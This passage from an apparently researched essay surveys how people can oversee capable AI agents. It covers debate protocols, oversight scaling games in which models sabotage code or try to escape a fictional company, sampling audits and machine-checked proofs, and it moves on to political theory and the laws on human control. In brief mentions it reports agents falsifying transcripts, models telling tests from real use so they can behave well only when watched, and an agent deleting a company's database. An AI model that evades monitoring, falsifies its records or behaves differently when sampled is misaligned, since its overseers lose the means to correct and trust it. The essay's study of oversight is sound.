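bits. For a million gates, that is 20 bits for the gate's number and 3 for the values, or 23 in all, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. A billion gates require 33. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, no debate can manage with fewer than log₂ n, so the method is close to the best possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge's reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, which covers essentially the whole class PSPACE.

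The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Alice has to write out a million values and Bob has to find the bad one, which a debater facing an obfuscated argument cannot do. The result also assumes that the judge is right about every bit, which matters because the debaters choose where the judge looks. A judge who is right about 99.999 percent of the million gates still misjudges 10 of them, and a dishonest Alice can put her false step at one of those 10. Debate can reduce the attention a judge needs almost to nothing, but only if the judge understands whichever step the debaters bring up.

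*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the follow-up from October 2026, drops the assumption of perfect play. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob then either shows that small errors in the subclaims would overturn her conclusion, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim for further debate. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of those papers, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a false subclaim by picking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

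After five such levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim is about one in a thousand. Around 3,000 repetitions would raise his chance of reaching one at least once to 95 percent. Each repetition ends with a verdict on one small subclaim, so at a minute per verdict a person would need 50 hours, though a model that predicts the person's verdicts could do the work instead. That is a lot for one question, but far less than judging all of the almost ten billion subclaims at the bottom of the full tree.

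The new protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee covers every question, not just the average one. The follow-up also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, collecting verdicts without using knowledge of how people reach them.

### Oversight across a capability gap

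Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and an attacker, which tries to get away with it. They score the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating)/400)).

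A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven, or about 9 percent.

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. Each model also has separate ratings as guard and as attacker in each of four games, and these ratings may rise quickly or slowly as general ability increases. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the guard inspects a program for sabotage. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

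Engels and colleagues then consider nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In an invented game, for example, every point of general ability adds one point of skill, and the guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable attacker. Against an attacker 400 points more capable, the guard wins half the time. With an intermediate overseer halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. But if the game favours the attacker by 200 points at equal ability, one step across the same gap succeeds 3 percent of the time, and two steps succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Nesting can therefore improve the odds for a guard that starts with an advantage, but it lowers them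 for a guard that starts at a disadvantage.

With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rate across a 400-point general gap is 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. Debate's rate is higher mainly because a judge who flips a coin would be right 50 percent of the time, while a guard that plays at random almost never wins the other games. So the guard contributes very little in Debate, too, at this gap.

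These figures are extrapolations from lines fitted to the ratings, and language models played all the guards, so a person's rating is unknown. People may do better than a low-rated model, since Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judges' accuracy but gave most weaker models no comparable gain. Engels and colleagues note that the sabotage in Backdoor Code was often obvious to humans. Real sabotage spread across several files would be harder to see.

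The differences between the games may be more useful than the four percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better guards but hardly better attackers. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than guards, mainly because stronger models more often wrote sabotage that worked, not because it was harder to spot. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the guard starts with an advantage and benefits more from added ability than the attacker does.

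None of this implies a calendar date. A rating gap doesn't show how fast models improve or how capable a trusted overseer will be by then. Even a known failure rate would have to be combined with how often people rely on the method. If each round of oversight had a 10 percent chance of ending human control for good, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven rounds. That would take seven years at one round a year or seven months at one a month, and developers partly control the pace.

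### From every action to the exceptions

People who supervise agents day to day usually run out of attention long before they run into something they can't understand. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27 to 65 percent of the tools agents use. A bank that uses agents to sign up customers would find it impractical to store and process a record of every step, and several companies hold parts of that record.

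Automatic monitoring has become much cheaper. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous text once added 23 percent to computing costs and now add about 1 percent, because a light check runs on everything and an expensive one runs only on the small share that the first flags. Human review has had no such improvement. Deciding whether an agent discriminated against a customer or made a defensible choice takes someone who knows banking. Security analysts already sort through thousands of alerts a day and report high rates of burnout.

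*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) models what happens when agents' output outgrows a fixed capacity for review. In an invented example with the same structure, 5 percent of all changes are faulty, and reviewers can read 100 changes a day and recognise 80 percent of the faulty ones among them.

| Changes per day | Faulty | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
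| 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4 | 496 |

The reviewers in the last row are as skilled as those in the other rows but catch less than 1 percent of the faults. Asking them to read faster may be worse than leaving most changes unread. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as the workload grows, and finds that sending this reviewer every action lets more danger through than sending fewer. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data from real people, but it agrees with what Anthropic found about approval fatigue.

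People can save attention by deciding only the exceptional cases. An automatic reviewer can pick these out, or the agent can do so by asking for help. Overman and Bayati (2025) study the second approach in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
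|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | The planned action runs | The planned action runs |
| The agent asks | The planned action runs | The person keeps the action, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

Overman and Bayati deliberately let the person intervene only in the bottom right corner, to represent agents so autonomous that forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. They prove that an agent that gains by asking less often cannot make the person worse off if asking is a burden and a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing only their own behaviour. Rewards are unlikely to fit together this way by chance, so Overman and Bayati treat the fit as a specification for whoever sets the rewards.

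They first tested the idea on a grid where lava had appeared after the agent's training. The simulated person did not know where the agent was going and, when asked, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the person learned to oversee there, and the agent reached its goal without any violations. So a judge who understands very little of a task can still be useful if the danger is easy to recognise. In a more realistic test, two language models learned the roles of agent and person in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and safety violations fell. As in the experiments by Engels and colleagues, a model stood in for the person.

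An agent should ask when the harm it expects to prevent outweighs the burden of asking. If a question takes five minutes of an engineer's time, a bad deletion wastes 30 hours of work, and the engineer would stop 80 percent of bad deletions, the agent should ask whenever a deletion has more than about a 0.35 percent chance of being bad. But the agent has to recognise that chance. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database treated the deletion as a reasonable step, so it would probably not have asked. An agent with aims of its own could choose never to ask. Overman and Bayati designed the game for the less dramatic problem of people who trust an agent too much or cannot keep up with it. For irreversible actions, a fixed rule that requires the agent to ask is safer.

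### What a sample can catch

If people see only exceptions, they learn nothing about faults that neither the agent nor the automatic reviewer noticed. They can look for these by reviewing a random sample of all actions. If people review a share p of the actions and recognise a bad one with probability d, each bad action has a chance pd of being caught. The chance of catching at least one of k bad actions is

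1 − (1 − pd)^k.

Here attention sets p, and understanding sets d. The table uses d = 80 percent.

| Bad actions | Reviewing 1% | Reviewing 10% | Reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| 10 | 8% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Reading a sample of an AI agent's actions suits faults that recur and that people can repair. If an agent writes the same kind of careless code 500 times, people who read only one action in a hundred will almost certainly notice. They can then fix the cause and search the records for the other cases. On average, about 125 bad actions will have happened by the first catch, which is tolerable for careless code. But an agent can delete a company's only copy of its data in a single action. People reading a 1 percent sample would catch that action less than 1 percent of the time,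 and only after the data was gone.

The formula also assumes that the reviewers' chances of recognising each bad action are independent. If reviewers instead always recognise 80 percent of the kinds of fault and never recognise the other 20 percent, seeing more examples of an unrecognised kind does not help them. If an agent commits one kind of fault 500 times, the chance of discovering it from a 1 percent sample is then just under 80 percent instead of 98 percent, and further sampling cannot raise it above 80 percent. As agents grow more capable, more of their faults may be of kinds that reviewers never recognise.

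People should also draw the sample only after the actions have happened, and the agent should not know beforehand which actions they will read. An agent that knew could behave well in those alone, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The records must also be genuine, and the falsified transcripts from OpenAI's agents show that people can't assume they are.

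Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring most heavily where the stakes are highest. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them irreversible, and people have time to review 100. A random sample would include about 2 of the irreversible actions. If people review all 20 before those actions run, they can still sample 80 of the other 980, or about 8 percent instead of 10. This weakens the sample only slightly and lets them stop most of the irreversible mistakes they can recognise.

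### From actions to rules

When agents produce far more work than people can usefully sample, or work that people cannot judge case by case, people can still set the rules that a machine applies to each case. Gholinejad argues that people should shift from checking changes in a program to checking the decisions and agreements behind them, such as which team owns a piece of data or why a limit exists. These decisions and agreements are short, rarely change, and are far fewer than the program changes. An engineer who cannot follow an agent's new storage system may still be able to decide that no agent may delete customer records less than seven years old.

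Each application of such a rule is an acting check. People decide on the rule instead of each action, and they will not see most of the cases in which a machine misapplies it. Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from the approach, and the paper also contains evidence that rules go out of date. Among 452 of the most popular public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, about 49 percent had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that mentioned locations within the project, between 9.5 and 22 percent of those locations no longer existed or could not be found, depending on how one reads the references. A broken reference isn't necessarily harmful, but a faster agent will apply an outdated rule more often before anyone notices.

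People can also write rules for matters of judgment. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had experts explain how they evaluate AI answers on subjects such as politics and health, turned the explanations into written standards, and had an automatic judge apply them. On neutrality, two experts applying the standards reached an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The automatic judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.86 against the experts' consensus. The standards evidently capture much of the experts' judgment. But the experts still disagreed on some cases when applying the standards, and those cases have no settled human judgment for the machine to copy.

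A rule can also leave out something its author took for granted. Suppose an engineer asks for a sorting program and requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. A machine can prove that it does, but a person has to notice that the requirement should also have said that no items may disappear.

### A proof checked by machine and a statement judged by people

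Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the theory's equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. Physicists use this framework to describe the strong nuclear force, among others. According to company dates quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, the model produced a written proof on September 9 and finished translating it into Lean on October 16. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

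OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, which declared itself satisfied on November 10. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Lean had established that the conclusion follows, so the committee only needed to check what the conclusion was.

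That question turned out to be hard as well. The existence of Yang–Mills theory is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved the wrong kind of existence. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs that show only that a sequence of approximations has some limit, without establishing important properties of that limit. Woit thinks OpenAI's proof is one of these. The committee, which includes Jaffe, accepted it as settling existence, and Witten told The Economist that it was a "very important milestone". Lean cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether the proved statement is the one the problem asks for. Woit had pointed out in March, in *Formalization of QFT?*, that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, so anyone who writes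 one in Lean has to choose a definition.

People can also be wrong about what a machine has checked. OpenAI's solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, came with a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper believing that Lean had verified it would have been mistaken, even though the result is correct.

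The machine's part of the work is much more secure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on November 20 has about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program does all the checking, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a fault in one is unlikely to be in the others. The core program also follows fixed logical rules, unlike the AI model that found the proof. Two copies of the same model lack this independence when they review each other's work.

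Experts already rely on such checks before they understand a result. Yuen had been interested in quantum parallel repetition since proving a weaker result in 2016. In August 2026, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that an AI proof of the problem was correct, citing its Lean version, although he had not yet studied it. This is reasonable in mathematics, where the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Few other tasks have a statement that a machine can check. Before an agent deletes a database, a company could formally require that no program still uses it, but nobody has a formal definition of data the company will later want.

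### Forecasts and warning signs

Forecasts published in 2026 for when AI will surpass human experts differ by as much as two decades. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published the same month, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), gives median dates for when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that happens this century. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Both groups answered in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics.

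There is no single date at which human verdicts stop working, because people can check much that they could not have produced, and the gap between human and AI ability differs greatly between fields. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six models on 413 difficult questions of the kind that European executives face. Human experts solved over 90 percent, while the best model solved about half. In physics, by contrast, leading models now solve most well-posed problems with a definite answer. An organisation therefore needs to watch for signs in its own field that its human judges are failing.

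The clearest sign that a reviewer can no longer tell harmful actions from harmless ones is a catch rate that falls towards the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who rejects 30 percent of each is not telling them apart, although the overall rejection rate might make the review look strict. Organisations can measure both rates by mixing in cases whose answers they know, and should repeat the test whenever they change the model. A related sign is that verdicts depend on how long or confident an answer is, and no longer change when someone secretly replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

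How far human judgment can stretch also depends on whether more time improves the verdicts. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that standard tests had counted as wrong. On three tests drawn from public sources, they reviewed 152 questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The question, the answer key or the grader was at fault in 148 cases, and the model in only 4. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity. On CritPt, a set of advanced research problems, Sol's score rose from 32.3 percent to 87.5 percent after experts repaired or removed faulty questions and worked out the answers themselves.

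On those three tests, when a question that Sol always failed was marked "wrong", the fault had become more likely to lie in the test than in the answer. But physicists who took the time could still work out which was right, so they still understood enough to judge. If experts with more time, better tools and the strongest available critic did no better than they had at a glance, the problem would be their lack of understanding, and adding reviewers would not solve it. The organisation would then have to find something else for people to decide, such as a rule or the statement of a problem, or not use the system for that task.

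Steady audit results are not enough to rule this out. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how audited performance can stay flat while true performance falls, if auditors find a shrinking share of the failures. Suppose a system does 900 tasks properly and fails at 100, and auditors find half of the failures. They count 900 successes and 50 failures, a success rate of 95 percent, when the true rate is 90 percent. A later system also does 900 tasks properly but fails at 500, and its failures are harder to detect, so auditors find only a tenth of them. They again count 50 failures and calculate a 95 percent success rate, but the true rate is now 64 percent. If auditors know what share of failures they detect, they can estimate the true number by dividing the failures they found by that share. They can estimate the share by planting failures, but only if these are as hard to find as the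 real ones.

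## Whether people are owed the last word

People object to decisions because of who made them as well as because they are wrong, so a machine's better judgment does not by itself mean that people should step aside. A patient may refuse an operation that a surgeon rightly recommends, and the surgeon has no right to operate anyway. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better entitles someone to be in charge.

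Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds the same distinction in a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, to inform a sentence but not determine it, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Later research found COMPAS no better at prediction than untrained volunteers, so the case leaves open the harder question of what people are owed when the machine is more accurate.

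### Domination without harm

Republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome, offers one answer. Its standard example of an unfree person is a slave, who remains unfree even under a kind master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains why by distinguishing interference from domination. Someone interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates that person by having the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never use it.

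An employer who could fire staff for their political views might still let them say what they like at election time. The staff would then speak freely, but only because the employer allows it. Pettit (2009) compares such people to a horse with a loose rein, and holds that a person is free only when there is "no one in the saddle". *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes another of Pettit's images, a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could close one at little cost.

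Domination in this sense depends on what the powerful decide about, not on how well they decide. Pettit is concerned with basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, speaking, moving house and making contracts. These liberties are protected well enough if people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A spam filter that hides a newsletter doesn't threaten this, but a system that can close someone's only bank account may.

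Power over people is not domination if they control it. Citizens control a government partly by choosing who serves in it and partly by contestation, which means challenging its decisions and being able to get them changed. They can challenge decisions in court, in the media or in the streets. Contestation does not give each person a veto. Pettit describes residents who learn that the state will build a prison near their homes. They may hate the decision, but if the process was fair and they had an equal share in controlling it, they have reason to think it was just tough luck and not the result of ill will.

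The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the real complaint is about ranking below another person. He holds that only human beings can be someone's superior in this way, so the people running a machine could be, but not the machine itself. Pettit's account covers any agent with the power to interfere at will, including a company or a state. The choice between the two views matters mainly if nobody runs the machines.

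### Depending on an accurate machine

An AI check that acts without a human judge can interfere with people's important choices, such as paying the rent from their own accounts. If they cannot find out why it acted, get the decision changed or have the system replaced, they do not control its power. By Pettit's definition they are then dominated, even if the system is right every time. This includes people whom the system has never blocked, because it could still block them.

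One of Pettit's examples fits automatic reviewers well. A local council hires lifeguards and gives them plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. If the lifeguards also had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate everyone on the beach. With better judgment, they would turn away fewer good swimmers, but everyone would still need their permission to swim.

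It is less obvious who dominates customers when the reviewer is a machine. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its own representation of them, and some AI systems may qualify. But the company that runs an automatic reviewer writes its rules and can switch it off, so customers depend mainly on the company's will. The remedies are familiar, such as lawsuits, regulators and rival companies, but they would stop working if nobody could change the system or switch it off.

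Many researchers hope to build a superintelligent AI system that cares about people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would then be like the pets of a kind owner, free to run around the house only because the owner allows it. Sparrow argues that it would not be enough for the system to ask people what they want and then do it, because people must also be able to stop a power that fails to convince them, as citizens can in the last resort by overthrowing their government. Even if the system were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, people would not be free as long as it could harm them if it wanted to.

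Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. Following other writers, Sparrow assumes without trying to prove it that such a system could defeat every attempt to limit it. The argument therefore does not apply to today's AI checks that act without a human judge, some of which the people affected can avoid. A programmer who dislikes Claude Code's automatic reviewer can leave auto mode, but the customers whose records the agent handles cannot, so they have the stronger claim to some other form of control.

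Removing an acting check can also leave people more dominated. Without fraud controls, account holders would be at the mercy of thieves, and Pettit expects the state to protect citizens from one another as well as from itself. The argument from domination therefore supports giving people control over acting checks rather than abolishing them.

### Control in name only

Several writers think that having a person make or approve each decision, an obvious way to give people control, often makes matters worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell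 on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. This moves the human decision from individual cases to the adoption of the system, when there is still time to gather evidence.

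A company may also prefer weak oversight. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the company, while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. Like the EDPS, they think reviewers need information and real authority, but they also require expertise. Without all three, oversight becomes "performative". An employee who approves 300 account closures a day probably lacks at least one of them, even though the employee's name appears on the form.

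Organisations can also shift blame onto the machine. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system is responsible for using its output. Under this rule, the organisation is answerable even if no employee controlled the decision.

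Rost takes the objection further, arguing that an override on paper is worth little if people can't use it in practice, and that a large capability gap may leave them unable to. Few legislators can check a central bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. One of these controls may work when another fails. Rost argues that a very large gap would weaken them all at once, because people could no longer tell whether the results were good, the answers made sense or a sanction was working.

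There is also a positive case for deferring to a better judge. Rost cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A bank customer has good reason to want thieves kept out, and may do best by accepting the machine's decisions. But Raz's argument holds only if people can check the authority's record. Rost adds that a system far more capable than its judges could influence the measurements they use.

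These objections are strong against requiring a person to sign off each decision, but weaker against letting people contest decisions, because people can challenge a system without understanding how it works. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, the UK government used an algorithm to assign grades. It systematically marked down students at disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government dropped it and used teachers' assessments instead. The students could challenge their grades without refuting the statistics because they knew their own work, could see who had lost out, and could put public pressure on a government that wanted to be re-elected.

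Involving staff does not by itself provide this kind of control. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes both the exam case and a fraud-detection system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the flags because frontline staff relied on the same opaque output.

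Having a person hear a challenge may also matter for reasons other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may intend a human to play in an automated process, including correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, and slowing things down. These roles have different requirements. An employee needs data and training to catch errors, for example, but needs time to listen to treat a customer with respect. If lawmakers do not specify which role they want, the employee may be unable to perform either.

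### A balance of machines in place of votes and courts

If people can no longer judge a powerful AI system, other AI systems might restrain it on their behalf. Even if this worked and the systems did not collude, it would still be unclear whether people would be free under this arrangement in the way citizens are under a constitution that divides power.

The comparison has some merit, because a citizen rarely restrains a minister in person. Courts and parliaments do it, often in disputes that the citizen never hears about and could not follow. Similarly, a bank's AI system might be unable to close accounts without good cause because a regulator's system and an auditor's system would each stop it. The account holder would not need to understand any of these systems. Pettit thinks that a state may be able to enforce fair and uniform laws only if its branches check one another. Rost expects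 that any workable scheme for a superintelligent authority would need several systems that check one another, but treats their effect on domination as an open question.

The comparison weakens because, in Pettit's account, the people hold the balance in place by upholding the constitution that divides the branches. James Madison, defending the division of powers in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), likewise called dependence on the people the "primary control" on government and the other safeguards "auxiliary". Citizens can vote out a government, sue it, strike, protest and in the last resort refuse to obey, but people protected only by a stand-off between machines can do none of these things to the machines.

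Such people also have no say if the balance changes. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland, partly to preserve the balance of power among themselves, and the balance survived. AI systems could similarly settle a dispute over computing power or electricity in a way that suits all of them and harms people, and no system would have a reason to object.

However, a defender of the balance can find support in Pettit. Kolodny objected that citizens are always dominated, since others might band together against them. Pettit answers that a group that might form does not yet have power over anyone. By the same reasoning, AI systems that might combine against people do not dominate them now. If each system's rivals reliably block it from interfering, perhaps no machine dominates anyone.

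This defence covers only the actions that the rivals would block. Pettit also describes a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would support an insult to a newcomer. They dominate the newcomer without having made any plan. AI systems would be in a similar position over any harm that each knew the others would ignore. If the regulator's and auditor's systems look only for large losses, the bank's system can close a small customer's account without being blocked. Contestation lets people raise the harms they care about themselves, including those that the powerful parties would ignore.

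A better design would restrict what the systems can do together. Pettit compares citizens controlling a government to drivers following the rules of the road. The rules let drivers avoid collisions together but give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. AI systems that could only veto certain actions, under fixed rules, would be much less dangerous than systems free to make plans. But someone has to write the rules and be able to change them. If people do, they still have the last word on the rules, even if not on each action, so the balance has not replaced their control.

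Citizens' means of control are imperfect. Some minorities lose every vote, lawsuits cost money, and many residents are not citizens. Votes and court orders also depend on the obedience of people who command force. If AI systems controlled most of the economy and the weapons, an election would restrain them only if they were disposed to respect the result. The political objection to a balance of machines is therefore most useful before such a transfer of power, as a reason not to make it.

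### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet propose adding AI to the existing system of checks and balances as a fourth actor, alongside people, the state and companies. They call something an actor if others must adapt to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. Their examples include fraud systems that freeze bank accounts and moderation systems that suspend users. They do not mean that AI systems are conscious or should have legal personality.

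Their proposal lists ways each actor can put pressure on the others. The entries that involve AI are roughly these.

| Actor | What it can do to AI | What AI can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Refuse to use it, steer it, organise against it | Manipulate choices, drain attention, polarise |
| The state | Pass laws, ban it, nationalise it, shut it down | Outpace regulation, spread misinformation |
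| Companies | Own it, control its training data, limit its abilities | Automate decisions, displace workers, disrupt markets |

Most of the entries for AI in the right-hand column describe harm or disruption, and hardly any would protect anyone. Madison's branches check one another by vetoing laws or refusing money, which can spare citizens a bad decision. The list therefore shows why AI needs checks better than it shows how AI could provide them. Companies also own most of the AI systems, and a company can reprogram a system that obstructs it. Treating AI as a separate actor could then draw attention away from the owner, as the Dutch tax authority tried to do.

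Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would keep human control rather than replace it with AI systems balancing one another. Their list treats AI as one actor and has no entry for AI systems checking one another. They would require a human override in high-stakes fields, let communities refuse an AI system in their area, and end an AI system's authority to decide unless people renew it. They also suggest banning AI from decisions such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Their reason, which fits Pettit's account well, is that people and institutions that fail can explain themselves, apologise and reform, while an AI system has only borrowed authority and depends on people to repair the trust it loses.

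### What laws and policies require

"Human control" can mean that a person must decide, that a person must be able to intervene, or that the people affected can appeal later. The table sorts two European laws, a company's draft code and a prime minister's proposal by the kind of human control each includes, as of December 2026.

| | Human decision first | Power to intervene | Later appeal | Status |
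|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for some biometric identification | Yes | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with broad exceptions | On request, under two of the exceptions | Yes, under the same two | In application since May 2018 |
| Microsoft's draft code | Not a general rule | Yes | No | Draft, for use from 2027 |
| Burnham's proposal | Not specified | Yes, in principle | Not specified | Aim for international talks in 2027 |

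Article 14 of the AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the courts. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must appoint competent overseers and, as Reed and colleagues note, suspend a system if they have reason to think it may pose a risk.

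These duties were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into such products. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents, which are meant to work largely without people. Many agents will not count as high-risk.

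Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, so in practice the article often works as a right of appeal.

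Adding a token human to a decision does not necessarily exempt an organisation from Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The court considered what determined the outcome rather than who formally issued the decision. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed allowing companies to use the article's exception for decisions necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. Britain loosened its version of the article in 2025 but kept the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest decisions.

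*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training. The code would make it easier for whoever is in charge of a model to stop it, but it gives nothing to people affected by the model's decisions.

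On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Burnham is mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, so "control" most naturally means that people can stop or redirect its development. His call creates no legal duty and leaves open whether an individual could challenge an automated decision.

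### One closed account

A hypothetical bank in the EU uses an AI system to detect fraud. One Friday evening, the system closes the account of a freelance translator who has just received several large payments from abroad. In an average month, it marks 1,000 accounts for closure, of which 900 belong to fraudsters and 100 to honest customers.

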